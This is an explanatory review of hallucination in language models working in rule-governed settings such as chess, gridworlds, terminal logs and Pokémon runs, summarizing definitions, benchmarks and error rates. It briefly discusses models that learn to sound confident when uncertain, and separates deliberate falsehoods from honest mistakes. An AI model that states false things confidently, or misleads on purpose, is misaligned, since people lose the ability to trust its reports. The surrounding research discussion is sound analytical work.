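# Grounding and hallucination in language models that act in rule-governed environments

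## Rules, states and false statements

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. People use these models to answer questions and write code, but also to perform tasks such as playing chess by writing out moves, narrating a game for an audience, or operating a computer by issuing commands and reading the results. In all of these jobs, models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, a failure usually called hallucination. A model playing chess may refer to a bishop that was captured ten moves ago, and a model operating a web page may report pressing a button that the page does not have.

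Researchers have used the word "hallucination" in conflicting ways. In machine translation it first meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In summarization it came to cover any detail that the source does not support, even a correct one, and in question answering it now mostly means a factual error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict with an example. A model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would count the reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher would count it as correct.

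Games and software make the disagreement easier to settle, because they come with an exact record of the facts.

### Why a program can do the judging

A rule-governed environment consists of states, allowed actions and transitions. A state is everything that is true in the environment at one moment. In chess, the state includes where each piece stands, whose turn it is, and some facts from earlier play, such as whether a king still has the right to castle. For each state *s*, the rules determine the allowed actions, and for each allowed action *a*, the next state *s′* (or the odds of each possible next state, when dice or shuffled cards are involved). A computer's file system fits the same description, with files and running programs as the state and typed commands as the actions.

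To check an ordinary factual claim, someone has to find a source, read it and decide whether it supports the claim, and two careful people can disagree. A chess program can check a claim about the current position or the legal moves without this work, because it already needs the exact position and the rules to run the game.

The amount of computing needed to check a claim depends on the type of claim. A program checks a claim about the present or past state of a game by looking up the square or the record of moves, and a false claim of this type is a *state error*. It checks a claim about what a player may do by comparing the action with the list of legal ones. A *rule error* is a claim or action that the rules do not allow, or a rule that the model made up. The program checks a claim about what an action would lead to by simulating the move on a copy of the board and inspecting the result,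 and a false claim of this type is a *prediction error*. These checks don't require a human judge, so a researcher can generate thousands of questions, as *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) did for chess, small grid-shaped worlds and command-line tasks.

### The reference-world definition

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (December 2025, revised June 2026) bases its general definition on a *reference world*, W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states, and H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue and logs of earlier actions). R is the set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history can occur.

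The history is included because some rules depend on earlier positions. In chess, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but the board doesn't show how often a position has occurred. A checker with only the current position would have to return "unknown" for the claim that it is a repeat, so it needs the list of moves to decide.

Around the reference world Liu and colleagues put a view function V, a conflict policy P and a truth function T. The view is the part of the world that the model gets to see for a given input *x*. The conflict policy settles which source wins when two of them disagree: if a prompt contains a diagram with a pawn on a5 and a line of text with the same pawn on a6, somebody has to decide which one counts. The truth function takes a single claim *c* and returns true, false or unknown. With C(*y*) for the set of claims in an output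 *y*, the definition reads:

*y* hallucinates if and only if some claim *c* in C(*y*) has T(*x*, *c*) = false, given W and P.

The truth of a claim depends on the whole reference world, including the parts the model has no access to. One of the paper's examples is a model with no documents to consult that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination even though the model had no source to misread. Likewise, a model playing cards hallucinates if it guesses an opponent's hidden card wrongly, but not if it guesses correctly on little evidence. Claims with the value "unknown" do not make an output a hallucination, but a single false claim does. A page of commentary with one false claim in fifty sentences therefore gets the same label as a page that is entirely false.

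Actions can imply claims too. In another of the paper's examples, an agent (a model that acts through software) is told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has buttons marked "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" but no "Submit" button. The agent issues a command to click "Submit" anyway. The command presupposes that the button exists, which is false in the reference world, here the structure of the page.

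### Four statements about one position

Chess software commonly records positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, a one-line text code that grew out of a shorthand which the Scottish journalist David Forsyth published in 1883. Here is a position with only four pieces:

`4k3/8/8/p7/8/8/8/R3K3 w - - 0 1`

The code runs from the eighth rank (the row on Black's side) down to the first, with a slash between ranks. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and a digit counts empty squares in a row. So `4k3` means four empty squares, the black king, and three more empty squares. The letters after the board give the side to move (`w`, White) and any castling rights (a dash, so none). The next dash means that no *en passant* capture, a special pawn capture, is available. The last two numbers count the moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the moves of the game.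 Drawn out, the board looks like this:

```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  p . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  R . . . K . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Suppose that a model playing White produces four statements about it.

The statement "I can take the pawn on a5" is true. White's rook is on a1, the pawn is Black's, and a2, a3 and a4 are empty. The Laws of Chess, which the international federation FIDE publishes, let a rook move along its file (column) or rank and capture an enemy piece by landing on its square. Taking the pawn does not expose the white king, because Black has nothing left that could attack e1.

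The statement "Black has a bishop" is false because the only lowercase letters in the board part of the code are `k` and `p`, which stand for a black king and a black pawn. This is a state error, and a program can find it by reading the string.

The statement "My rook can go to a8" is a rule error because the move is illegal. The pawn on a5 stands between the rook and a8, and a rook cannot pass over another piece (ChessBase's *Rules 03*, a reprint of the rules in a chess program's help pages). The claim is tempting because a8 is empty and lies on the rook's file.

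Whether *"After I take the pawn I can give check on a8 next move"* is true depends on Black's reply. Once the pawn is gone, Black has only the king, which must move to d8, f8, d7, e7 or f7. The rook on a5 attacks none of these squares. Moving the rook to a8 gives check if the king has gone to d8 or f8, but not if it has gone to d7, e7 or f7. If the claim means that the check will be available whatever Black does, it is false and counts as a prediction error. If it is only a forecast about this particular game, its truth is unknown until Black moves. Without the words "on a8", the claim would be true in every case, because the rook can check a king on the seventh rank from a7.

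The labels sort claims by what they are about and leave the cause open. A model that offers to move its rook to a8 may have overlooked the pawn or failed to apply the rule against passing over pieces. Asking it what stands on a5 would help to distinguish the two. Castling is a clearer case. White's king and rook are on their home squares with nothing between them, so castling appears legal from the diagram alone, but the dash in the FEN rules it out. Anyone scoring the claim "I can castle" would call it a rule error, even though the missing fact is part of the state.

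A model is grounded when its words depend on the state and rules they are about. If someone shifts the black pawn from a5 to b5, a grounded player stops offering to capture on a5 and may instead propose moving the rook to a8, which is now legal.

### Poor plans, ignored instructions and lies

Many bad outputs contain no false claim. In the position above, a model playing White might describe the board accurately but move the king to e2 instead of taking a free pawn. It could also describe the board accurately but capture with the rook when the user asked for a king move. Liu and colleagues class the first as a planning error and the second as an instruction-following error. A clearer display of the board would not fix either error, because the model already reads the board correctly.

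Lies are harder to classify, because a speaker who makes a false claim in order to mislead may know the state exactly. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for incorrect beliefs about the reference world, and they separate these from what they call incentive errors, where a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formal definition, however, considers only the claims in the output, so it counts a deliberate falsehood as a hallucination, just like an honest mistake. It is probably best to read the definition as identifying false claims, and to require further evidence about the model before calling one a mistake or a lie. A program that compares sentences with a board cannot provide that evidence.

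### The view that guessing is the problem

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) focus more on why training produces so many hallucinations than on what counts as one. They argue that training and testing reward guessing.

Part of the argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors arise here even when the collection contains none. They convert the model into a classifier. Take a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as "valid" if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They then show that

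error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid responses ÷ erroneous responses) − (miscalibration).

Miscalibration here is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies, which pretraining tends to make small. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones is also small for a question like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So wherever a model cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, it will generate invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on errors implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

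Later training could correct this by teaching models to answer "I don't know", but according to Kalai and colleagues, the scoring of most benchmarks rewards guessing instead. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, which is more than a blank earns. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of three points, for example, *t* is 0.75, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

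Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added an experiment to the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. In another run, they told the models in each question that abstaining would earn half credit, which sets the same 50% confidence threshold for guessing as a one-point penalty for errors. In that run, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 on a scale that subtracts a point for each error. The other three models' scores moved in the same directions. This is decent evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful precaution, but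 the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show what would happen to a model whose developers trained it under the new scoring.

Liu and colleagues reply that abstaining does not correct an agent's wrong picture of the world. They imagine an agent whose internal picture of a web page is missing the page's "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will say that it does not know how to continue, which avoids a false statement, but it still will not submit the form.

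The reply is correct about the form, but under Liu and colleagues' own definition, the agent that admits defeat has not hallucinated, because it has made no false claim. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a model with a poor internal picture can avoid hallucinating by staying silent, and that a model with an excellent one can hallucinate by being overconfident about what it cannot see. Their short description of hallucination, "inaccurate world modeling", therefore fits their definition only loosely. Kalai and colleagues do not attribute every error to missing facts either, and have a separate category for errors that come from a poor model. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out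 and got 1.

Misreading a chess position looks much more like miscounting letters than inventing a birthday. The whole board is in the prompt, so "I don't know" is a strange answer when the question is what stands on a5. Games also penalize abstaining, since chess players must move on their turn. The incentive account should explain errors better when the model sees only part of the state, as with hidden cards or a long terminal log that omits the file the question is about.

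Some researchers hold that no amount of training or rescoring can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a system that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system never states a falsehood, but few people would want to use it.

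### What somebody still has to choose

Even with a perfect record of the state, a person has to decide what the claims are. "My rook can go to a8" is false if it means this move but true if it means "sooner or later", because the rook can take the pawn and reach a8 on the following move whatever Black does. Someone must also decide how to divide the text into claims. "Black's extra bishop controls the long diagonal" could count as one, two or three false claims, and the hallucination rate per claim depends on that count. Liu and colleagues accept that whoever designs the test must still choose how to extract claims, and that hedged or probabilistic statements ("Black may still have a bishop") may need their own rules.

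The conflict policy is the same kind of choice. Liu and colleagues do not think that every task has one correct order of precedence among its sources. They defend the definition by arguing that evaluators already make these decisions without stating them, and that two results are comparable only once the decisions are stated.

For open questions about the real world, nobody has a complete reference world, so an evaluator has to use a bounded one, such as a dated copy of an encyclopedia. "False" then means inconsistent with that copy. Chess comes far closer to having a complete reference world, but its official rules still have gaps. In the preface to the current Laws of Chess, FIDE (2022) acknowledges that they cannot cover every situation that may arise in a game, and advises settling the remaining cases by analogy with those the Laws do regulate.

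## Reading and tracking the state

To describe a chess position correctly, a model has to read the board in its prompt. If the prompt contains only a list of moves, the model has to work out where the pieces now stand. To say what a capture would lead to, it has to simulate the move. If it can't see enough to answer a question, as when a card is hidden in a card game, it has to decline to answer. A model can make a false statement because it fails at any of these steps, and each kind of failure needs a different fix. A clearer diagram helps a model that misreads the board, but not one that guesses at a hidden card.

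Liu and colleagues built *HalluWorld* (May 2026) to measure these steps separately. Its questions come from three kinds of environment:

- **Gridworlds** are floor plans of squares on which an agent walks about, picks up keys and opens doors. *HalluWorld* has 33 such levels with 839 questions. Some levels add rivers that carry objects along at a fixed speed, floods that advance one row per step, or gates that open when something weighs down a plate.
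- **Chess** has 350 questions, 50 for each of seven types. The positions come from puzzles on the website Lichess, and a program then plays about 14 random legal moves so that a model cannot rely on having seen the position before.
- **Terminal** questions, 529 in all, concern records of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, working on 110 software tasks by typing commands. Each record runs to roughly 30,000 to 60,000 characters.

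The questions fall into five categories. *Perceptual* questions are about the current view, while *memory* questions require the model to piece together information from earlier observations. *Causal* questions are mostly about the effects of an action or mechanism, so a wrong answer is usually a prediction error. *Uncertainty* questions test whether the model reports that the evidence is insufficient, and *compound* questions combine several of these demands. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the position is always fully determined.

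The "hallucination rate" in the results is the share of wrong answers. This is broader than the definition in the previous section, because a needless "can't determine" or a reply that ends too early presumably also counts as wrong.

### Reading is easier than predicting

In the gridworlds, the best models almost never misread the current view, but they get about a quarter of the causal questions wrong. "Reasoning" in the table marks models, such as DeepSeek-R1, that write out their working before answering.

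| Gridworld error rate | Overall | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 5.0% | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (no reasoning) | 5.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 6.4% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 6.8% | 0.3% | 5.5% | 26.0% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
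| Kimi K2.6 (no reasoning) | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 47.4% | 1.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 34.9% | 39.0% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 28.7% |

All the models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and no scores for later models seem to have appeared. The rates therefore no longer describe the best models, although the differences between categories may last longer.

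The remaining perceptual errors often look like pattern completion. In one level, a red ball sits among rows of blue balls. When asked for the color of the ball at the red ball's position, GPT-4o and o3-mini both answered "blue".

In a typical memory level, a river carries objects east, and a notice beside it lists where they started. The model has to compute where the objects are now from the number of steps, but models often gave the positions on the notice instead. GPT-5.5 answered 10.0% of the questions wrongly after six steps and 22.9% after nine.

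Models that look equal overall can differ sharply on causal levels. In a room where water rises one row per step, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors at predicting which squares would still be passable, while o3 got 43.3% wrong. Two other levels share a layout, but in one a gate stays open once it has opened, and in the other it locks again when the agent removes the key. On the relocking version, Kimi K2.6 got 95% of the questions wrong when a notice stated the rule and 100% wrong when there was no notice. Without the notice, a model can only infer the rule from how the gate has behaved so far. Some "causal" errors may therefore be wrong guesses about an unstated rule by a model that simulates well enough once it knows the rule.

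### Chess, where half the score can be luck

| Chess error rate | Overall | Perceptual | Causal | Memory | Compound | Overall, with a wrong FEN added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 24.7% | 22.7% | 48.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (no reasoning) | 33.3% | 28.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
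| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 48.3% | 47.3% | 43.0% | 85.4% | 26.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 51.3% | 53.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 57.8% |

All three types of perceptual question are yes-or-no questions about a piece: whether a player can legally capture it, whether it has a defender when attacked, and whether it is "hanging" (attacked and undefended). If the answers are evenly split, random guessing would get 50% of them wrong, so GPT-4o's error rate of 51.3% gives no sign that it read the board.

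One of the two causal question types is whether a move would leave the side to move in check, which has a yes-or-no answer. The other is how many pieces lose all their defenders after one or two moves. Claude Opus 4.6 would score close to its 50% if it answered every check question correctly and every counting question wrongly, but other mixtures would give the same total. Liu and colleagues' published averages combine the two types, so they do not establish that Claude is bad at simulating chess moves in general.

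Guessing helps much less with the remaining questions. For the memory type, the model gets 25 to 88 moves without a board and has to count the pieces one side lost. For the compound type, it reads more than forty moves and has to produce a legal next move. GPT-5.5 with reasoning made no mistakes on either, so it kept track of a whole game from text alone. The memory type has only about 48 questions, so one answer shifts the rate by two percentage points.

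The perceptual questions require different skills in the two environments. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of them wrong in the gridworlds and 47.3% in chess. A gridworld question may ask only for the color of a ball. To decide whether White can legally capture a pawn, a model has to trace lines across the board and check that the capturing piece is not shielding its own king. Liu and colleagues deliberately included many captures that are illegal for this reason, so a model may identify every piece's position correctly and still answer wrongly because it misapplies a rule. Their conclusion that perception is "near-solved" for leading models holds for reading values off a display, but for relations between pieces it holds only for some models, and for GPT-5.5 only with reasoning on.

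### The terminal, and when to say "cannot determine"

| Terminal error rate | Overall | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Compound | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (reasoning) | 5.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 10.2% | 8.6% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 15.7% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.4% | 39.4% |
| GLM-5 (no reasoning) | 26.3% | 34.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 33.7% |
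| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 35.2% | 34.3% | 35.9% | 39.6% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (no reasoning) | 56.5% | 57.1% | 49.1% | 56.6% | 47.2% | 73.1% |

The order of difficulty here is almost the reverse of that in the gridworlds. GPT-5.5 gets under 1% of the causal questions wrong, but 23.1% of the uncertainty questions. Liu and colleagues interpret the uncertainty errors as a failure to abstain when the right answer is "cannot determine", and conclude that abstaining is much harder in long, messy records than in the gridworlds.

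The terminal answers are less trustworthy than those for the gridworlds and chess, which come from the simulator or a chess engine. In the terminal part, another model, GPT-5.4, wrote both the questions and the answers from the commands and the recorded file changes. It also rated each question for clarity and difficulty, and Liu and colleagues used the ratings to choose which questions to keep. A program scores replies against GPT-5.4's answers, so if GPT-5.4 misread a log, a model that read it correctly would lose the point. GPT-5.5 comes from the same developer and may share some of GPT-5.4's misreadings, which would inflate its score.

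The uncertainty questions seem especially exposed to this. In one example, a script that was supposed to fine-tune a model saved all the expected output files without training anything. Asked whether the saved weights contain updates from the training data, a model should answer "contradicted", according to the key. The script's code supports that answer, which is a firm no rather than an abstention. The other uncertainty example in Liu and colleagues' paper has the same keyed answer. So the 23.1% probably mixes overconfidence with disagreement about which label fits. The researchers also cut the middle out of any record longer than 60,000 characters. If the cut removed the evidence for a question, "cannot determine" would become the right answer based on what the model saw, but the key would stay the same.

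### How the format changes the error rate

*HalluWorld* presents its gridworlds in three formats: a list of objects with their positions, a map drawn in text characters, and a "memory" format that combines the two and adds earlier observations. GPT-5.5 got 1.1% of questions wrong with the list, 3.1% with the map and 21.3% with the memory format. Liu and colleagues call format an independent driver of hallucination.

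The 21.3% mostly reflects harder questions, though, because every causal level appears only in the memory format, so it is not a fair comparison with the other formats. The list and the map share most of their levels, and the gap between them depends on the model. The gap is under four points for each of the eight best configurations, but GPT-4o-mini scored 18.8% with the list and 39.5% with the map.

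The paper's stronger statements about format conflict with its own data. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy falls to nearly zero for all models on a level about rotated viewpoints when the models see the map. But that level is missing from their list of every combination of level and format on which at least five models got 20% or more wrong. GPT-5.5's perceptual error rate of 0.4% is also too low to be consistent with such a drop.

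*HalluWorld* includes a second comparison, in which models answer questions during a walk through a level. Most levels appear in two formats, a list and a map. Models did better with the list in five of the six perceptual levels, by 1.3 to 21.5 points. They usually did better with the map in levels with unseen rooms or unreliable signposts. On the largest level, an eight-zone adventure, their error rate was 39 points lower with the list than with the map.

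Other researchers have found grids helpful. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) tested models on StepGame, where a text describes objects' positions relative to one another and the model has to combine up to ten of these relations. Models that first turned the text into a grid did best, especially on long chains, and small models gained up to 25%. A model that draws a grid only has to calculate the positions from statements like "left of" and "above" once.

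A format can also take over work that the model does badly. In a puzzle where the player connects islands with bridges, *TopoBench* (2026) gave a model tools that returned the board as a text drawing. The drawing contained all the necessary information, but to find out how many bridges an island still needed, the model had to scan in four directions and add up symbols. Another set of tools returned that number directly, and accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. The board was the same, but the second set of tools had already done part of the reasoning. When a model seems to "read" one format better than another, the difference may therefore come from what a program computed before the model saw anything.

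### Written notices against observation

Liu and colleagues also report that models consistently rely on written testimony over what they observe. Their most surprising evidence is that even an accurate notice can increase errors. On the level with the gate that stays open, Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of the questions wrong without a notice and 42.0% wrong with a notice that correctly stated the rule.

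Other models do not follow this pattern. Of the 15 configurations tested, eight made fewer errors with the accurate notice, five made more, and two made the same number. GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell from 28.7% to 8.8%. Another level uses the same layout with a false notice about the gate, and nine of the 15 did better there than with the accurate one. That level also contains a correct annotation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false notice, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a general tendency to believe whatever is written.

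The chess questions offer a better-controlled test. Liu and colleagues showed models a diagram of the correct board along with a FEN code in which two pieces had swapped places. GPT-5.5's error rate on causal questions rose from 1% to 9%, and o3's from 2% to 11%. The incorrect FEN distracted even the strongest models, though this was perhaps reasonable. The models were meant to trust the diagram, but a FEN is an ordinary way to state a position, and a model that hasn't been told which source to trust has no strong reason to prefer the diagram. Several weaker models got better at producing legal moves. GPT-4o's error rate on those questions fell from 90% to 46%, presumably because a code with two misplaced pieces still shows most of the board, which the model otherwise has to rebuild from forty moves.

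The effect can be much larger when the observation is an image. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), agents had to work out from a mirror which figure in the scene was their own body. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.905, but its score fell to 0.143 when the prompt misstated the color of its body, even though the mirror was still there. Agents often looked into the mirror before acting and then failed to act on what it showed. Models varied widely in how well they resisted the false statement. Taken with the gate levels, this suggests that how much text influences an agent depends on the model and on how hard the observation is to read.

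### What longer reasoning does

In chess, reasoning cuts GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%, and that of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 60.9% to 22.4%. But reasoning models could write up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of working, while the others had 256 tokens for their whole reply. That is fewer than 200 words, too few to trace the lines of attack on a chessboard in much detail. Liu and colleagues say that their terminal results give an upper bound on the difference in ability and are not a controlled comparison. The wrong answers without reasoning also don't prove that the model lacked the relevant facts. In text gridworlds, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often represent the state more reliably than their behavior reflects.

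On terminal questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved steadily, from 79.2% correct without reasoning to 86.2% at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 rose from 86.4% to 94.9% with a little reasoning and barely changed after that. Its accuracy on the uncertainty questions varied erratically, from 80.8% with no reasoning to 76.9% at the medium setting, 84.3% at the high one and 78.6% at the highest. There were about 104 such questions, so a difference of a few answers would account for much of this variation.

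In the gridworlds, reasoning lowered the perceptual error rates of both Claude models but unexpectedly raised their causal error rates, from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus 4.6 and from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's causal error rate reached 27.1% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. GPT-5.5's causal error rate stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every setting they tried, so if this is the mechanism, it doesn't affect all models.

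The scores for individual levels suggest a narrower explanation. Liu and colleagues publish separate scores for the six hardest of the nine causal levels. On those six, reasoning slightly lowered the average error rate, from about 31% to 29% for Opus and from 30% to 28% for Sonnet. The overall increase must therefore come from the three easier levels: the flood room, a room with a fire barrier, and a choice between three paths. If all nine levels count equally, both models went from almost no errors on these three to about 17%. Inventing intermediate states should cause the most errors where the simulation is longest and the rules interact, but the average error rate rose only on the easier levels. Reasoning may have led the models to reinterpret a few questions, for example about whether a square floods at the start or the end of a step. Checking this would require reading the models' written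 reasoning.

### Answering along the way

An agent has to keep track of a state that its own actions change. Liu and colleagues approximated this by asking models questions during a walk through the level, adding each action and observation to a running conversation. They compared the answers with the same models' answers about the same states without the conversation. With the conversation, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 40.7% to 27.4%. Five of the 12 models improved significantly, and none got significantly worse.

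Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to feedback between action and perception, but GPT-5.4-mini chose the steps for every model, so the models that answered took no actions themselves. The gain may have come just from receiving the history in order, one step at a time.

On levels with several rooms, the error rate rose by 6.5 percentage points with each fifth of the route, while in the other categories it stayed roughly level or fell slightly. The paper also gives a median rise of 6.6 points across all levels, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The multi-room levels come closest to the demands of long tasks. In long tasks, the history also eventually becomes too long to keep, so the agent has to rely on notes.

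### False notes

In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game for the Game Boy. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes the result. The model had trouble reading the screen, so Zhang's harness extracted the relevant facts from the game's memory and supplied them as text. When he temporarily removed the images, the model played about as well as before. Misreading the screen was therefore not the main source of its errors about the game.

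The harness kept the model's recent actions in the prompt and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns. It compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model also maintained a list of goals, which stayed in the prompt.

In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes he wants tea, an item that does not exist in the original. Gemini had apparently picked up the tea from text about the remakes, and it spent many hours looking for it. Google describes this as one of several such fixations and calls the worst form "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into the goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. A false sentence does more damage in a summary than in an ordinary answer because it comes back on every later turn as part of the view, next to facts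 that the harness read from the game. The model then chooses actions that fit the false sentence and writes the next summary from a record of those actions.

Zhang had added a critic, a second instance of Gemini that examined the play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. The critic saw the same prompt as the player, including its goals and summaries, and Google lists it as one of the causes of fixations. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play like someone new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Several of the earlier hallucinations did not return, and the run took 406.5 hours, compared with 813 for the first. The second run also had a finished harness and a newer version of the model, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the instruction. Google says the instruction may also have deprived the model of useful knowledge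 in a few places.

Anthropic's Claude played *Pokémon Red*, a sister version of the game, and had similar trouble with a simpler harness. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (December 2025), which draws on a long-time viewer's notes, reports that the model progressed smoothly when its own notes were right, but a single false note could delay it for days. It also repeatedly mistook other things for what it was looking for. After hours of searching for an elevator, it identified a gray wall as the elevator, although it had seen the real one earlier.

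*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (early 2026) found that the model still depended on its notes but was better at recovering. After walking past an item that it needed much later, it eventually worked out what was missing and went back. Claude finished the game later in 2026 with a setup that included changes to the harness, though *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) warns that the game is too long and expensive to serve as a rigorous benchmark. *On Getting Unstuck* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when asked about its favorite moments of being stuck, identified a common theme of writing down a false belief and then proceeding as if it were true. A model's explanation of past runs is weak evidence by itself, but this one matches what viewers saw.

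These examples come from a handful of runs. A more systematic study, *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), found that models rarely invent memories in normal use but do so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates. Bookkeeping tasks were affected most, because one invented payment changes the final balance. Models also have trouble noticing when a true note has gone out of date. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) reports that the best model scored 55.2% on STALE, a 2026 test of this ability with 400 scenarios.

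One remedy is to check a fact before storing it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) has a model judge several times whether the source supports the fact, and rejects the fact if the average score is low. This reduced false memories on three benchmarks with four models. It also rejected some correct facts, mainly ones that the source only implies.

Deleting a bad note may not remove the error it introduced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that store general lessons from past tasks. A wrong lesson affects what the agent does on the next task, and the agent then draws a new lesson from the record of that task, which can repeat the error. Wang and colleagues instead kept the raw records and outcomes and had the agent write fresh guidance for each task. Of the memory designs they compared, this one had the highest overall success rate and used the fewest model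 calls on average.

In a game, a program can also write some of the notes. Zhang's harness did this for the map. Whenever Gemini explored a square, the harness read the square's type from the game's memory and stored it, so the map could not contain a square that the model had imagined. The goals and summaries had no such protection, so the imagined tea could remain in them.

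## Applying written rules

A model can read the state correctly and still get the rules wrong. The cause is hard to identify in ordinary chess, because the model learned the rules from its training text and the prompt rarely contains them. Researchers can test this more cleanly by putting the complete rules in the prompt, in a language that a program can also execute, and comparing the model's answer with the program's.

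### Games written in logic

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, used a framework from Stanford in which a player receives the rules of a game only when the game begins. The rules come in the Game Description Language (GDL). A state is a list of facts, such as `(cell 3 4 blank)`, and the rules derive the legal actions and the facts of the next state. A board game might contain this rule:

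```
(<= (next (cell ?x ?y blank))
    (does ?player (move ?piece ?x ?y ?x2 ?y2)))
```

The arrow means "if", and words with a question mark are variables. If a player moves a piece away from square (x, y), that square is blank in the next state.

Two conventions of GDL matter for the errors below. First, any fact that the rules cannot derive is false. Second, the old state disappears after every move, so a fact survives only if some rule derives it again. For example, a pawn that nobody touches stays on its square because a rule copies it there.

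The February 2026 study covered 35 games, including chess, Othello, several kinds of checkers and a Rubik's cube. Each model received the whole rule file and had to reply with only the answer. A simulator ran the same rules, and the table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the simulator's output.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B |
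|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next state after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List all legal actions | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five moves from the start | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

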